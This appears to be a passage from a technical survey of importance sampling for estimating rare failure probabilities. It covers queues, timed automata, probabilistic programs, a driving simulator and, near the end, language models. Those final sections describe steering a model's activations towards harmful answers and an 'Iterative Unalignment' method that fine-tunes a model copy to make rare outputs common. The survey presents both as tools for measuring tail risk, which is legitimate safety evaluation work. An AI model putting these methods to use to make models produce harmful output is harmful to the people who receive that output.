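As in the zero-variance chain, the factors along a failing run cancel exactly, so every failing run has weight μ•(f(s₀)). Every other run counts as zero. The expected value must be p, so a sampled run fails with probability p/μ•(f(s₀)). Since a probability can't exceed 1, p is at most μ•(f(s₀)).

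The number of failing runs therefore has a binomial distribution. The analyst can compute an exact binomial interval for the probability of failure under the proposal and multiply both ends by μ•(f(s₀)). The resulting interval contains p with at least the stated confidence at any sample size, and there are no rare runs with enormous weights that could invalidate it.

The swapped random walk described earlier works this way, with v(k) = 9ᵏ⁻¹⁰ for k ≥ 1 and v(0) = 0.

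The number of runs needed for a relative error of δ is (μ•(f(s₀))/p − 1)/δ². A relative error of 10% takes 50 runs if the smaller chain overestimates p by a factor of 1.5, and about 100,000 if the factor is 1,000. Barbot recommends keeping the two probabilities within about three orders of magnitude of each other.

### Proving the inequality by coupling

Barbot and colleagues prove the inequality from the structure of the model, because checking it numerically in every state would defeat the purpose of having a smaller chain. In the example of two queues in a row, failure means that the total number of customers reaches N before both queues are empty. The smaller chain allows at most R customers in the second queue and keeps any others in the first. The customers held back take longer to leave, which makes an overflow more likely.

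Suppose that R = 2 and that the queues contain 3 and 4 customers. The function f maps this state to (5, 2). If a customer leaves the second queue, the original system moves to (3, 3), which f maps to (4, 2). In the smaller chain, the same event changes (5, 2) to (5, 1). Both states have six customers, but (5, 1) has more of them in the first queue. The inequality holds here if an overflow is at least as likely from (5, 1) as from (4, 2).

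A coupling proves this without calculating either probability. Two copies of the smaller chain, one starting at (5, 1) and the other at (4, 2), receive the same arrivals and services. The first copy starts with at least as many customers as the second, both in total and in its first queue. Checking each possible event shows that this remains true, so whenever the second copy overflows, the first has overflowed too.

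The full proof pairs each transition of the original chain with a transition of the smaller one that has the same probability. It then shows that, in every pair, the smaller chain moves to a state at least as likely to lead to failure. Averaging over the transitions gives the inequality. The argument works for any N and R, so the analyst doesn't have to repeat it for larger systems.

### Results on queues and walkers

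With an arrival rate of 0.1, service rates of 0.45 and N = 50, p is 3.8 × 10⁻³¹. Barbot and colleagues used R = 4 and 20,000 runs and got an interval 9.6 × 10⁻³³ wide. The published interval for the subsolution method of Dupuis and colleagues, with the same number of runs, was 6.4 × 10⁻³² wide. That method would need about 44 times as many runs to get an equally narrow interval.

The largest test used rates of 0.32, 0.34 and 0.34, with N = 5,000, which gives a chain of 25 million states. The estimate was 7.1 × 10⁻¹³⁰, with an interval 1.2 × 10⁻¹³⁰ wide. Solving the smaller chain took 51 minutes and the simulation another 18. PRISM's exact calculation hadn't finished after 12 hours. PRISM did finish for N up to 1,000, and its results agreed with the estimates.

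The paper claims a saving in computing time by a factor of 10¹²⁰, which is extrapolated from the approximate number of runs that plain simulation would need. Almost any working method would show an enormous saving over plain simulation at such a small p, so the comparison with subsolutions is more informative.

Another test used several walkers moving between positions 1 and 15. Each walker represents a process that finishes at position 1 or aborts at 15. Neighbouring walkers affect each other's moves, and the system fails if a majority abort. The smaller chain ignores these interactions, so it only needs to record how many walkers are at each position.

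With 11 walkers, the original chain has 8 × 10¹² states and the smaller one about 4.5 million. The estimate was 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁸, with an interval a tenth as wide as the estimate itself, but it took 321,000 runs and almost 19 hours. We infer from the width of the interval that only about one run in a hundred failed.

The original chain can be infinite. Barbot and colleagues estimated the probability that the second queue reaches 50 customers before it empties, with no limit on the first queue. Their smaller chain treats 29 or more customers in the first queue as an endless supply. They ran 5,000 simulations in 13 seconds and got an estimate of 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ with an interval 7.2 × 10⁻¹² wide.

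### When the smaller chain is a poor match

The method did not work on a similar problem, estimating the probability that the second queue fills up before the first. In the smaller chain, the second queue always contained at least R customers. Even when R was small compared with the queue's capacity, this made that event far more likely than in the original system, so it occurred in very few simulated runs. Barbot and colleagues didn't find a better reduction.

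Barbot uses a small example to show how this can happen. From the initial state, a run moves to state 1 with probability ε and to state 2 otherwise. It then fails with probability 1 − ε from state 1 and ε from state 2, so p is about 2ε. If the smaller chain merges the two states, the merged state must have a failure probability of at least 1 − ε to satisfy the inequality. The upper bound on p is then close to 1. With ε = 10⁻⁹, only about two in a billion simulated runs still fail. To avoid this, the analyst has to know which states are dangerous before merging any.

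If the inequality fails in some states, the simulator can rescale the probabilities there. The estimate remains unbiased, but the weight of a failing run is then at least μ•(f(s₀)), with no upper limit. The exact interval therefore no longer applies, and the variance may be infinite.

The analyst has to design the smaller chain, define f and prove the coupling. Barbot and colleagues did the proofs by hand but suggest that theorem provers could do them. In his thesis, Barbot identifies a class of systems for which a program can construct the smaller chain.

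### Failures with a deadline

In *Importance Sampling for Model Checking of Continuous Time Markov Chains*, Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny extend the method to failures that occur before a deadline. They first add events that leave the state unchanged, so that events occur at the same average rate in every state. The number of events before the deadline then has a Poisson distribution. For each n, they estimate the probability of failure within n events and compute an exact interval for it. They then combine these intervals using the Poisson probabilities and add a bound on the error from ignoring very large n.

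The simulator now needs the smaller chain's failure probabilities for every number of steps remaining. For 10,000 steps, storing them all takes 10,000 long lists of numbers. The program can instead keep about 200 lists and recompute the others as needed, or keep about 15 with considerably more computation.

They tested this on several queues in a row. The system fails if the queues contain more than 50 customers within 100 time units and before they empty. The width of each final interval was a tenth of the estimate, and the chance that an interval misses the true value was at most 0.0012. However, PRISM computed the answer faster and with less memory for up to four queues.

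### Removing dead ends from timed systems

Failures can also be rare because they require events to happen within narrow time windows. Stochastic timed automata describe such systems with clocks, random delays and conditions on when each action is allowed. Suppose a system waits for a time distributed uniformly between zero and a million seconds, then takes action A or B. Action A leads to failure but is possible only in the last second, when A and B are equally likely. The failure probability is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁷.

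*Importance Sampling for Stochastic Timed Automata* (Jegourel, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) removes every dead end, a state from which failure is no longer possible. This amounts to setting v(s) to 0 in dead ends and to 1 everywhere else. The program finds dead ends by symbolic analysis, which handles whole ranges of clock values at once. The simulator then samples only delays and actions that keep failure possible. In the example, it picks a time in the last second and takes action A, so every run has the correct weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

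Each step multiplies the weight by the nominal probability of avoiding dead ends, so no weight exceeds 1. The variance of one run is therefore never higher than in plain simulation. The model checker Uppaal does the analysis automatically, so the user only has to write the model and the property.

The reduction in variance can be small if failure is unlikely for other reasons. In the climbing walk, the only dead end is state 0. If the simulator blocks the step from 1 to 0, every run eventually reaches 10, but it first returns to state 1 about 48 million times on average. We calculate that the variance of one run falls only by a factor of 11, which is far too little to make up for the longer runs.

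Jegourel and colleagues compared the variances the two methods achieved with one second of computing time. The ratio ranged from 0.9, slightly worse than plain simulation, to 2.7 million. The highest ratio was for a single process that had to finish three tasks by a deadline, with p ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. For two processes with six tasks and p ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, the ratio was only 1,100. Memory use reached 53 megabytes with four processes, compared with about 10 for plain simulation. Jegourel and colleagues say the memory needed for the symbolic analysis could be a limit.

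## Importance sampling over the execution traces of probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is ordinary code that also draws random values. Its branches and loops can depend on earlier draws, so runs can differ in which random choices they make and how many. General code lacks the restrictions that the timed automata and guarded commands of earlier sections place on what a modeller can write. A proposal for a general program has to work on every path through the code, including paths not yet observed in any run.

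### The probability of a trace

Suppose a controller program first draws whether its main sensor is broken, which happens with probability 10⁻⁶. If the sensor works, the program draws the sensor's error from a standard normal distribution and fails if the error exceeds 6. If the sensor is broken, the program draws the error of a cruder backup sensor, also from a standard normal distribution, and fails if it exceeds 3. The failure probability p is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹, and the broken-sensor branch accounts for 58% of it.

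Every random choice has an address, a name that identifies it within the run. Here the addresses are "broken", "main" and "backup". For a choice inside a loop, the address usually includes the iteration number. *Using probabilistic programs as proposals* (2018) defines a trace as a map from addresses to values. One trace of the controller is (broken: no, main: 1.3) and another is (broken: yes, backup: 0.4). No trace contains both "main" and "backup".

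The density of a trace x is the product of one factor for each address a that occurs in it:

f(x) = ∏ fₐ(xₐ | earlier choices)

For the first trace, this is 0.999999 × 0.171. To get a total probability, we integrate over the values separately for each possible set of addresses, then add the results. *Densities of Almost Surely Terminating Probabilistic Programs are Differentiable Almost Everywhere* (2020) defines this calculation for programs whose draws all lie between 0 and 1. Traces with n draws form an n-dimensional cube, and the space of all traces is the union of these cubes, each with its own volume. *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025) does the same for named addresses and values of mixed types. The total is 1 if the program stops with probability 1.

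The simulator can compute the weight as the program runs. The weight starts at 1, and at each address the simulator draws a value from the proposal's distribution qₐ and multiplies the weight by fₐ/qₐ. Choices whose distributions the proposal does not change contribute a factor of 1.

Random choices need names so that the proposal changes the right one. If it identified choices only by their order, the controller's second choice would be the main sensor's error in some runs and the backup's error in others. A tilt to a mean of 6 suits the main sensor, but it would push the backup's error far past its threshold of 3, and few of the backup's failures occur that far out.

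### A loop that fails after nine continuations

Suppose a loop continues with probability 0.1 after each iteration, and the program fails if the loop continues at least nine times. The failure probability is then p = 10⁻⁹. The obvious proposal raises the probability of continuing to 0.9.

A run with k continuations has nominal probability 0.1ᵏ × 0.9 and probability 0.9ᵏ × 0.1 under this proposal, so its weight is 9^(1−k). The second moment is

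Σ 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ × 9^(1−k), summed over k ≥ 9

which equals 21.1p². Here are the results for this proposal and two others that treat the first nine choices differently from the rest:

| Probability of continuing | Runs that fail | m₂ | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 throughout | 39% | 21.1 | 2,010 |
| 0.9 for the first nine choices, then 0.1 | 39% | 2.6 | 160 |
| 1 for the first nine choices, then 0.1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

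The first two proposals produce failures equally often, but most failures under the first add little to the estimate. Under the nominal distribution, 90% of failing runs stop right after the ninth continuation. Under the first proposal, only 10% do, each with a weight of 23p. The rest continue further, which failure doesn't require, and each extra continuation divides the weight by 9.

The value 0.9 is close to the best single probability, so better tuning would hardly help. The proposal has to depend on how many times the loop has already continued, and change once the failure has happened. A proposal with one parameter per line of code can't do this, and neither can one with one multiplier per guarded command. The relevant state in this example is a counter, but in a larger program it could be any combination of variables, and the analyst has to work out which ones matter.

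Part of the gain doesn't require a better proposal. Once the ninth continuation has happened, the run has failed whatever comes next, and the later factors of the weight average 1. The simulator can therefore stop multiplying at that point without biasing the estimate, and m₂ falls from 21.1 to 2.6. This works only if the simulator can detect the failure during the run and later events can't undo it.

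### Branches that the proposal never enters

Control flow makes it easy to violate the support condition by accident. In the controller example, a pilot sample of 10,000 nominal runs has only a 1% chance of containing a broken sensor. If the sample contains none, an adaptive method that fits the probability of "broken" without smoothing sets it to zero. The proposal then never enters the broken-sensor branch, and the estimate converges to 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 58% too low.

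Much of the work on such errors comes from Bayesian inference, where the goal is to find the posterior, which is the distribution of a program's hidden choices given some observed data. The zero-variance distribution g is the posterior when the observation is "the run failed", so the same tools apply in principle. However, ordinary data usually make some traces more plausible than others, while a failure indicator gives almost all traces zero likelihood and the rest the same likelihood.

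Wang, Hoffmann and Reps (2021), in *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types*, give an example of a faulty guide, their term for a proposal program. The model draws a positive real number x. If x is at least 2, it also draws a number y between 0 and 1. The guide draws x from a Poisson distribution and skips y when x is above 10. It therefore has two errors:

- it produces only whole numbers for x, which together have probability zero under the model
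- it produces no value for y in some runs where the model needs one

The second error may crash the program, which alerts the user, but the first can go unnoticed. At x = 3 the model's density is 0.149 and the Poisson probability is 0.195. A program that divides the density by the probability gets 0.76, which looks like an ordinary weight but is meaningless because the two quantities are of different kinds.

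A guide can also produce values that the model can't, for example by drawing a quantity that must be positive from a normal distribution. In importance sampling this only wastes runs, if the program gives impossible values zero weight. But it makes the reverse divergence infinite, which matters when a proposal is trained to minimize that divergence.

### Checking the support before the program runs

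A type system is a set of rules that a compiler uses to reject faulty programs before they run. In *Trace types and denotational semantics for sound programmable inference in probabilistic languages*, Lew, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2020) proposed making a program's type describe the traces it can produce as well as the value it returns. In the simplest form, used in *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023), the type includes a finite list of the distributions that the program samples from. The compiler can then compare the trace types of the model and the proposal.

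Wang, Hoffmann and Reps instead run the model and the guide side by side, exchanging messages. The guide draws each value and sends it to the model. When the model reaches a branch, it evaluates the condition and sends the guide its choice of branch. A guide type describes this exchange. For the example above, it amounts to "send a positive real number, then wait for a branch; in one branch stop, in the other send a number between 0 and 1". The faulty guide doesn't fit this type, so the compiler rejects it.

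The compiler works out guide types from the code, typically in a few milliseconds. Wang and colleagues prove that a model and a guide with the same guide type can produce the same traces, apart from sets of probability zero. The theorem also covers recursive programs, in which a procedure can call itself any number of times.

Both systems reject some valid programs because they must determine the support without running the code. According to Wang and colleagues, trace types allow loops with no fixed limit but not general recursion. They also can't handle an ordinary if-statement that changes the set of random choices, because the compiler generally can't determine which branch a run will take. Guide types handle both, but they require the guide to make its choices in the same order as the model, which trace types don't. Guide types also don't cover programs that create random values on demand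 and store them for reuse, as some models with an unlimited number of clusters do. Guide types accepted 25 of 29 benchmark programs, and trace types accepted 18.

For rare failures, guide types are stricter than the support condition, which lets a proposal leave out safe traces. They would reject the zero-variance proposal for the loop because it never stops before the ninth continuation. The restriction is almost harmless here, since continuing with probability 0.999 instead of 1 gives m₂ = 1.009. But guide types would also reject a proposal that confines a continuous input to the few small intervals where failures occur.

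The check also does not measure how often the proposal reaches a branch. A controller proposal that tilts the main sensor's error but leaves the probability of "broken" at 10⁻⁶ has the right type, but 10,000 runs would still almost always give an estimate 58% too low.

The right type also doesn't ensure that runs end. One program that Wang and colleagues use builds a random arithmetic expression. Each call either produces a number or calls itself twice to build the two halves of a sum. If a proposal raises the probability of the second option to 0.9 to get large expressions, only one run in nine finishes. The analyst can stop runs at some maximum length, but this leaves out any longer traces that fail.

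Wang and colleagues tested standard statistical models, such as regressions and hidden Markov models, and found that the checked programs ran about as fast as handwritten ones. The checked and handwritten programs took 5.4 and 5.3 seconds in one importance-sampling test, and 64 and 56 seconds in another. The experiments did not test whether a well-typed guide finds rare failures.

### Confining samples to regions that may fail

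Semantic importance sampling, by contrast, was built to estimate failure probabilities. Hansen, Wrage and colleagues (2015), in *Semantic Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, use the program's code to find the parts of the input space where failure is possible, and sample only there. Their tool takes a C program with a fixed list of independent random inputs and does the following:

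1. Translate the program into a logical formula that is true for exactly those inputs that violate an assertion. The tool unrolls each loop up to a maximum that the user states.
2. Convert each input to its quantile, so that the nominal distribution is uniform on a cube with sides from 0 to 1.
3. Ask a solver whether the cube contains any input that makes the formula true. If the solver proves that it doesn't, discard the cube. Otherwise split it in half along one input and repeat for each half.
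4. After L splits, stop and keep the remaining boxes. Each has nominal probability 2⁻ᴸ, so their total probability p* is the number of boxes divided by 2ᴸ.
5. Pick one of these boxes at random, draw a point uniformly inside it, and run the real program. Multiply the fraction of runs that fail by p*.

Every failing run has weight p*, so no run can dominate the estimate. As with the smaller Markov chains of Barbot and colleagues, p* is an upper bound on p, and an exact binomial interval is available. If the solver times out on a box, the tool keeps the box, which makes sampling less efficient but loses no failures.

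Disconnected failure regions cause no difficulty. In an example from the paper, an input is uniform between 0 and 10, and the program fails when it is between 2.99 and 3.01 or between 6.99 and 7.01. We calculate that ten splits leave six of 1,024 boxes and 68% of the runs then fail. About 50 runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with 25,000 for plain simulation.

The method would also work well on the loop, if the program stops at the ninth continuation. If each choice is a uniform number that must fall below 0.1 for the loop to continue, three splits per choice narrow it to the interval from 0 to 0.125, so 27 splits leave one box with p* = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. We calculate that this takes at most 55 solver calls, and then about 650 runs for a relative error of 10%. The analyst doesn't need a score or any idea of how the failure happens.

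The published tests used less rare failures. The next table shows the results for a relative error of 0.1%, with 12 splits. Running times include time spent in the solver.

| Problem | Inputs | p | Plain runs | Semantic runs | Plain time | Semantic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric formula | 2 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁶ | 580 s | 1 s |
| Air hockey puck | 2 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 687 s | 263 s |
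| Two senders with a deadline | 6 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.4 × 10⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 2,593 s | 571 s |
| Bouncing ball | 2 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 4.1 × 10⁸ | 13,619 s | 293 s |

The solver takes the same time whatever precision the user wants, so the method saves time mainly when plain simulation would take a long time. For a relative error of 1% on the air hockey problem, plain simulation took 7 seconds and the semantic method took 255 seconds.

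The weakest result was for the problem with six inputs, where the number of runs fell only by a factor of 5.6. Going from ten splits to twelve more than tripled the number of solver calls without reducing p*. With Hansen and colleagues' settings, twelve splits divide only three of the six inputs. More splits would help, but the number of boxes can grow very quickly. If the edge of the failure region runs diagonally across ten inputs and the program splits each input four times, the edge can pass through tens of billions of boxes.

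The method also needs source code that the solver can analyze and a limit on the number of iterations of every loop. The formula uses exact real numbers, but the compiled program rounds them, so a failure caused by rounding could lie in a box that the solver discarded.

### One control-flow path at a time

Another approach is to split the problem by the path a run takes through the code. Each path has a path condition, the set of constraints on the inputs that makes the program take it. If Pₖ is the probability of path k and pₖ is the probability of failure given that path, then

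p = Σ Pₖ pₖ

A single path has a fixed list of random choices, so tilting, design points and cross-entropy apply as they do to any model with a fixed set of inputs, except that the path condition limits the values the inputs can take. Hansen and colleagues describe a method that Mateus Borges and colleagues published in 2014 for estimating failure probabilities in software. It divides the inputs by path condition and samples each part separately, but doesn't change the distribution within a part.

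The controller has two paths, with known probabilities of 0.999999 and 10⁻⁶. Suppose we assign half of the runs to the first path and draw the main sensor's error from N(6, 1), then assign the other half to the second path and draw the backup's error from N(3, 1). We no longer have to wait for a broken sensor to occur by chance, and we calculate that about 470 runs in total give a relative error of 10%.

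Real programs have far more paths. Thirty independent if-statements in a row give about a billion, and a loop without a limit gives infinitely many. The analyst can't keep only the common paths, because whether the rest are negligible depends on p. If p is 10⁻⁹, paths with a total probability of 10⁻⁸ could contain every failure. And if the conditions are too complicated to calculate Pₖ exactly, estimating the probability of an unlikely path is itself a rare-event problem.

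A proposal program can also choose the path at random, using choices that the model doesn't have. For example, it might pick which of several parts to break, then set the inputs to match. If two of these hidden choices can lead to the same trace, the weight must use the trace's total probability over both. *Using probabilistic programs as proposals* treats this total as what the proposal program must supply. When the total is too hard to compute, the analyst can include the hidden choices in the run, as with the variational autoencoder described earlier.

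### Learned proposals for traces

A neural network can learn from example traces how to change each choice. Tuan Anh Le, Atılım Güneş Baydin and Frank Wood introduced inference compilation in 2017 for Bayesian inference with programs whose random choices vary from run to run. The user first runs the program many times from its nominal distribution and records each trace x and the simulated observation y. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, then learns to propose each choice from its address, the observation and the choices made so far. The training program adds a small output network for each address when that address first appears.

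Training minimises the average of −log q(x|y) over the simulated pairs. This is the same as minimising the forward divergence from the posterior to the proposal, averaged over observations in proportion to how often they occur. Training is slow, but the user does it only once and can then reuse the network for any new observation. Because the network receives the earlier choices as input, it could in principle learn to stop the loop after the ninth continuation.

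A proposal for guided inference still has to cover the right traces. *Type-Preserving, Dependence-Aware Guide Generation for Sound, Effective Amortized Probabilistic Inference* (Li, Ven and colleagues, 2023) combines the two lines of work by automatically generating guides for such reusable networks while preserving their types.

Averaging over observations is sensible when the user expects typical data, but it trains the network poorly for rare failures. If the observation is whether the run failed, failures make up a fraction p of the training objective. With p = 10⁻⁹, a million training runs contain 0.001 failures on average. The network would learn to reproduce safe runs, and it would have no output network for an address that occurs only on a rare path.

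The user could instead train the network in rounds with rising thresholds, as in the cross-entropy method. But this needs a score for how close each run came to failure, and each round can discover only branches that the previous proposal sampled. In the controller example, larger errors in the main sensor bring the system gradually closer to failure, while the broken sensor comes from a single random choice with probability 10⁻⁶ and has no near misses. Training on the highest-scoring runs would therefore tend to improve the proposal for the main sensor and miss the branch that accounts for most of the failure probability.

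## Tests on large simulators and language models

Some proposals for making AI safe would require failure probabilities for programs far larger than the controller example. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and co-authors propose checking an AI system against a world model (an executable model of the system and its surroundings) and a formal specification of what counts as safe. A verifier would prove that the system meets the specification in the model, or bound the probability that it doesn't. If the model is too complicated for a proof, the obvious fallback is to simulate it, but one run might involve thousands of random choices, and nobody would know in advance which combinations cause harm. Driving simulators and language models pose a similar problem.

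### A driving simulator with 500 inputs

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested software that drives a car among five others on a 2 km stretch of highway in California. The simulation has about 500 random inputs. Of these, 404 are weights of the neural network that controls the other cars, and most of the rest are starting positions, angles and speeds. They trained several networks to imitate drivers in recorded traffic, then fitted a normal distribution to the networks' weights. The score is the shortest time to collision during a run, and a run fails if its score is below a threshold.

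They chose the proposal by the cross-entropy method. Because errors multiply over so many inputs, they let the mean of each network weight move by at most 0.01 and kept the covariance fixed. The resulting proposals produced dangerous runs 2 to 20 times as often as plain simulation. For a driving policy that relies mainly on lidar, they compared the estimates with 1.3 million plain runs:

| Threshold (seconds) | 1.3 million plain runs | 100,000 runs from the proposal |
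|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | (1.24 ± 0.31) × 10⁻⁵ | (1.98 ± 0.89) × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.15 | (8.1 ± 0.8) × 10⁻⁵ | (6.6 ± 1.5) × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.19 | (1.33 ± 0.03) × 10⁻³ | (1.08 ± 0.10) × 10⁻³ |
| 0.20 | (1.86 ± 0.04) × 10⁻³ | (1.64 ± 0.14) × 10⁻³ |

The estimates roughly agree, although the third is 19% too low, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. But the comparison doesn't count the runs used to find the proposal, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. We calculate that 600,000 plain runs would give a standard error of about 0.45 × 10⁻⁵ at the lowest threshold, half that of the importance-sampling estimate, so the method saved no runs overall for this policy.

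The method did better on a second policy that drives from camera images, because the settings from the first policy could be reused and the search took only 20,000 runs. At the lowest threshold, the variance was about 6 times lower than with the same number of plain runs, or 4.6 times lower counting the search runs. At the highest threshold, the method was slightly worse than plain simulation. The published comparison for this policy used only 50,000 plain runs, and the plain estimate was higher at all four thresholds.

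The proposal also showed how the accidents happened. It boxed the car in and sped up the vehicles behind it by 20%. Many of the failures were sideswipes, partly because the score measures distance from the centre of the car and so rates a sideswipe as worse than a head-on or rear-end collision. O'Kelly and colleagues note that the failure probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate, and the same applies to any world model.

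### Language models as random programs

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws the next token using those probabilities. A response of 50 tokens is therefore an execution trace with 50 random choices, and its weight is a product of 50 ratios. GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses are possible.

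Language models are convenient for testing because anyone with the model's parameters can read the exact probability of each possible next token and change it. Their failures can also be as hard to describe as those of a world model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token. In 10,000 sampled responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

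### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues build a proposal by making the model less safe. They collect examples of safe and unsafe text, average the model's internal activations over each group, and take the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations during generation makes harmful answers more likely.

Two further settings keep the weights from becoming extreme. At every token, the proposal mixes the steered model's probabilities with the original model's. After a set number of tokens, it switches to the original model, so the remaining tokens multiply the weight by 1. A cross-entropy fit on a tenth of the requests selects the steering strength, the mixture share and the switching point, and the same proposal is used for every request.

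The mixture gives less protection than the defensive mixtures described earlier, because it applies at every token instead of once per run. With equal shares, each token can multiply the weight by up to 2, so the limit on the weight after 50 tokens is about 10¹⁵, which makes the early switch important.

The estimates matched plain simulation with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. However, the reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request, which contain only one failure on average at that probability. Angell and colleagues also left out requests whose plain samples contained no failures. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ therefore had about a 10% chance of being included, and, if included, its reference value would be at least ten times too high. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about accuracy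 below 10⁻⁴. Failures are also defined as outputs that another language model labels as harmful, so the estimates include that model's labeling mistakes.

### Iterative Unalignment

Steering requires examples of the failure, and tuning the proposal requires failing runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a proposal without either. Their proposal is a copy of the language model with small trainable changes to its parameters, which alter the next-token probabilities after every possible beginning of a response. Each of the 300 training steps works as follows:

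1. Draw 128 responses from the current proposal.
2. For each response, compute a surrogate S, a smooth function meant to increase as the failure becomes more likely, and a penalty R for departing from the original model.
3. Change the parameters to increase the average of S − λR, with the responses held fixed.
4. Adjust λ according to how uneven the importance weights are.

After training, the program freezes the proposal and draws fresh responses for the estimate.

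In the main tests, a response fails if it contains a particular token. The surrogate is the log-probability that the proposal gives to that token, averaged over all positions. It provides a gradient even if the token has never appeared.

The penalty is the sum, over token positions, of the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Its average is the reverse divergence of the whole proposal from the nominal distribution, not from the zero-variance distribution g. Yang and colleagues also tried the forward divergence from the nominal distribution, estimated from plain runs, but it worked poorly because almost none of those runs contained the failure.

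To adjust λ, the program divides the effective sample size by the number of runs and increases λ if this ratio is below a target. At first it uses all the runs and a target of 0.005. Once at least 10% of all runs fail, it uses only the failing runs and a target of 0.1. With 128 runs, the ratio in the first phase is at least 1/128, or about 0.0078, which is above the target. With the published settings, λ can therefore only decrease in the first phase, and we calculate that it can rise by at most 0.1% per step in the second. The starting value of λ probably matters more than one would expect for an adaptive method.

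### How accurate it was

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and on Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. For the 246 single-token events, they calculated reference values from plain runs. In each run, they added up the probability that the token would come next at every position before its first appearance. This sum has an expected value of exactly p, so its average over runs estimates p even if the token never appears. About a million runs gave reference values for the whole vocabulary at once, with relative errors of around 1% for probabilities near 10⁻⁹.

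They measure error as the number of orders of magnitude between the estimate and the true value, and report the 95th percentile over repeated estimates. The usual relative mean squared error would be misleading because it rates an estimator that always returns zero, with an error of 1, above plain simulation with 128 runs, which has an error of about 8 million when the true probability p is 10⁻⁹.

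The table shows how many runs of GPT-2 Small it took for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of p. The first two rows are averages over ten events each, and the last column is the saving in computing time after counting the time spent on training.

| Failure | p | Plain runs | Runs after training | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in a response of 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 8.7 × 10⁷ | 349 | 1,750 |
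| One token in a response of 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 9.2 × 10⁷ | 1,103 | 949 |
| Three tokens in a fixed order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁶ | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁵ | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three tokens in a fixed order | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁴ | 256 | 0.42 |

The average saving for single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ stayed above 800 at every accuracy level that Yang and colleagues plotted. The median saving across all single-token tests between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, including those on Gemma-2, was 5,670 for estimates within a factor of ten. Training can take longer than plain simulation when failures are more common (last row).

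These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The strictest level plotted allows an error of a factor of 3.2. With 128 runs after training, the 95th-percentile error on GPT-2 Small averaged about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 15, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

Yang and colleagues' variance formula helps to explain this error. If a fraction r of the proposal's runs fail, then

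m₂ = (1 + χ²)/r

where χ² measures how far the proposal's failing runs are from their nominal proportions. On five example events, r was between 0.17 and 0.62. If the failing runs had all had equal weights, 128 runs would have given a relative error below 20%. So the large errors come mostly from uneven weights, not from a shortage of failures.

For single tokens, the method that supplied the reference values is also the better estimator. We calculate from its published error that it would need about 5,600 plain runs to reach a relative error of 10% for the rarest 50-token event, while Iterative Unalignment uses 38,400 runs for training alone. Yang and colleagues left the reference method out of their comparison because it relies on a shortcut that most failures don't have.

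### Choosing among ordinary continuations

Other methods leave the next-token probabilities unchanged and select promising text. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply exponential tilting to whole responses, multiplying the probability of each by exp(−λφ), where φ is a score such as a readability index. They can't sample from this distribution directly, so they use a Markov chain that repeatedly cuts the current response at a random point, regenerates the rest with the original model, and accepts or rejects the new version. They run chains for several values of λ and combine the samples with mixture weights. The nominal probability cancels from these weights, but they have to estimate the normalising constants from the same samples.

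Their example is TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and they ask, among other things, how often it writes something very hard to read. Yang and colleagues later ran the method on five single-token events, using their own surrogate as the score and 1.38 times the computing budget of Iterative Unalignment. It worked well at p = 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ and estimated 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ when the true probability was 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. It found no failures for the three rarer events, whose probabilities ranged from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Iterative Unalignment was within a factor of 1.6 of the true probability on all five, though this was only one estimate per event.

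We think the choice of score explains much of the difference. The score favors beginnings that make the target token more likely, but the original model still samples the token. If the token has probability 10⁻⁹ after every beginning, selecting among beginnings cannot make it common. Iterative Unalignment can raise that probability directly. The comparison also used the same fairly weak range of tilts for every event, and Dorman and colleagues might have tuned the tilts differently.

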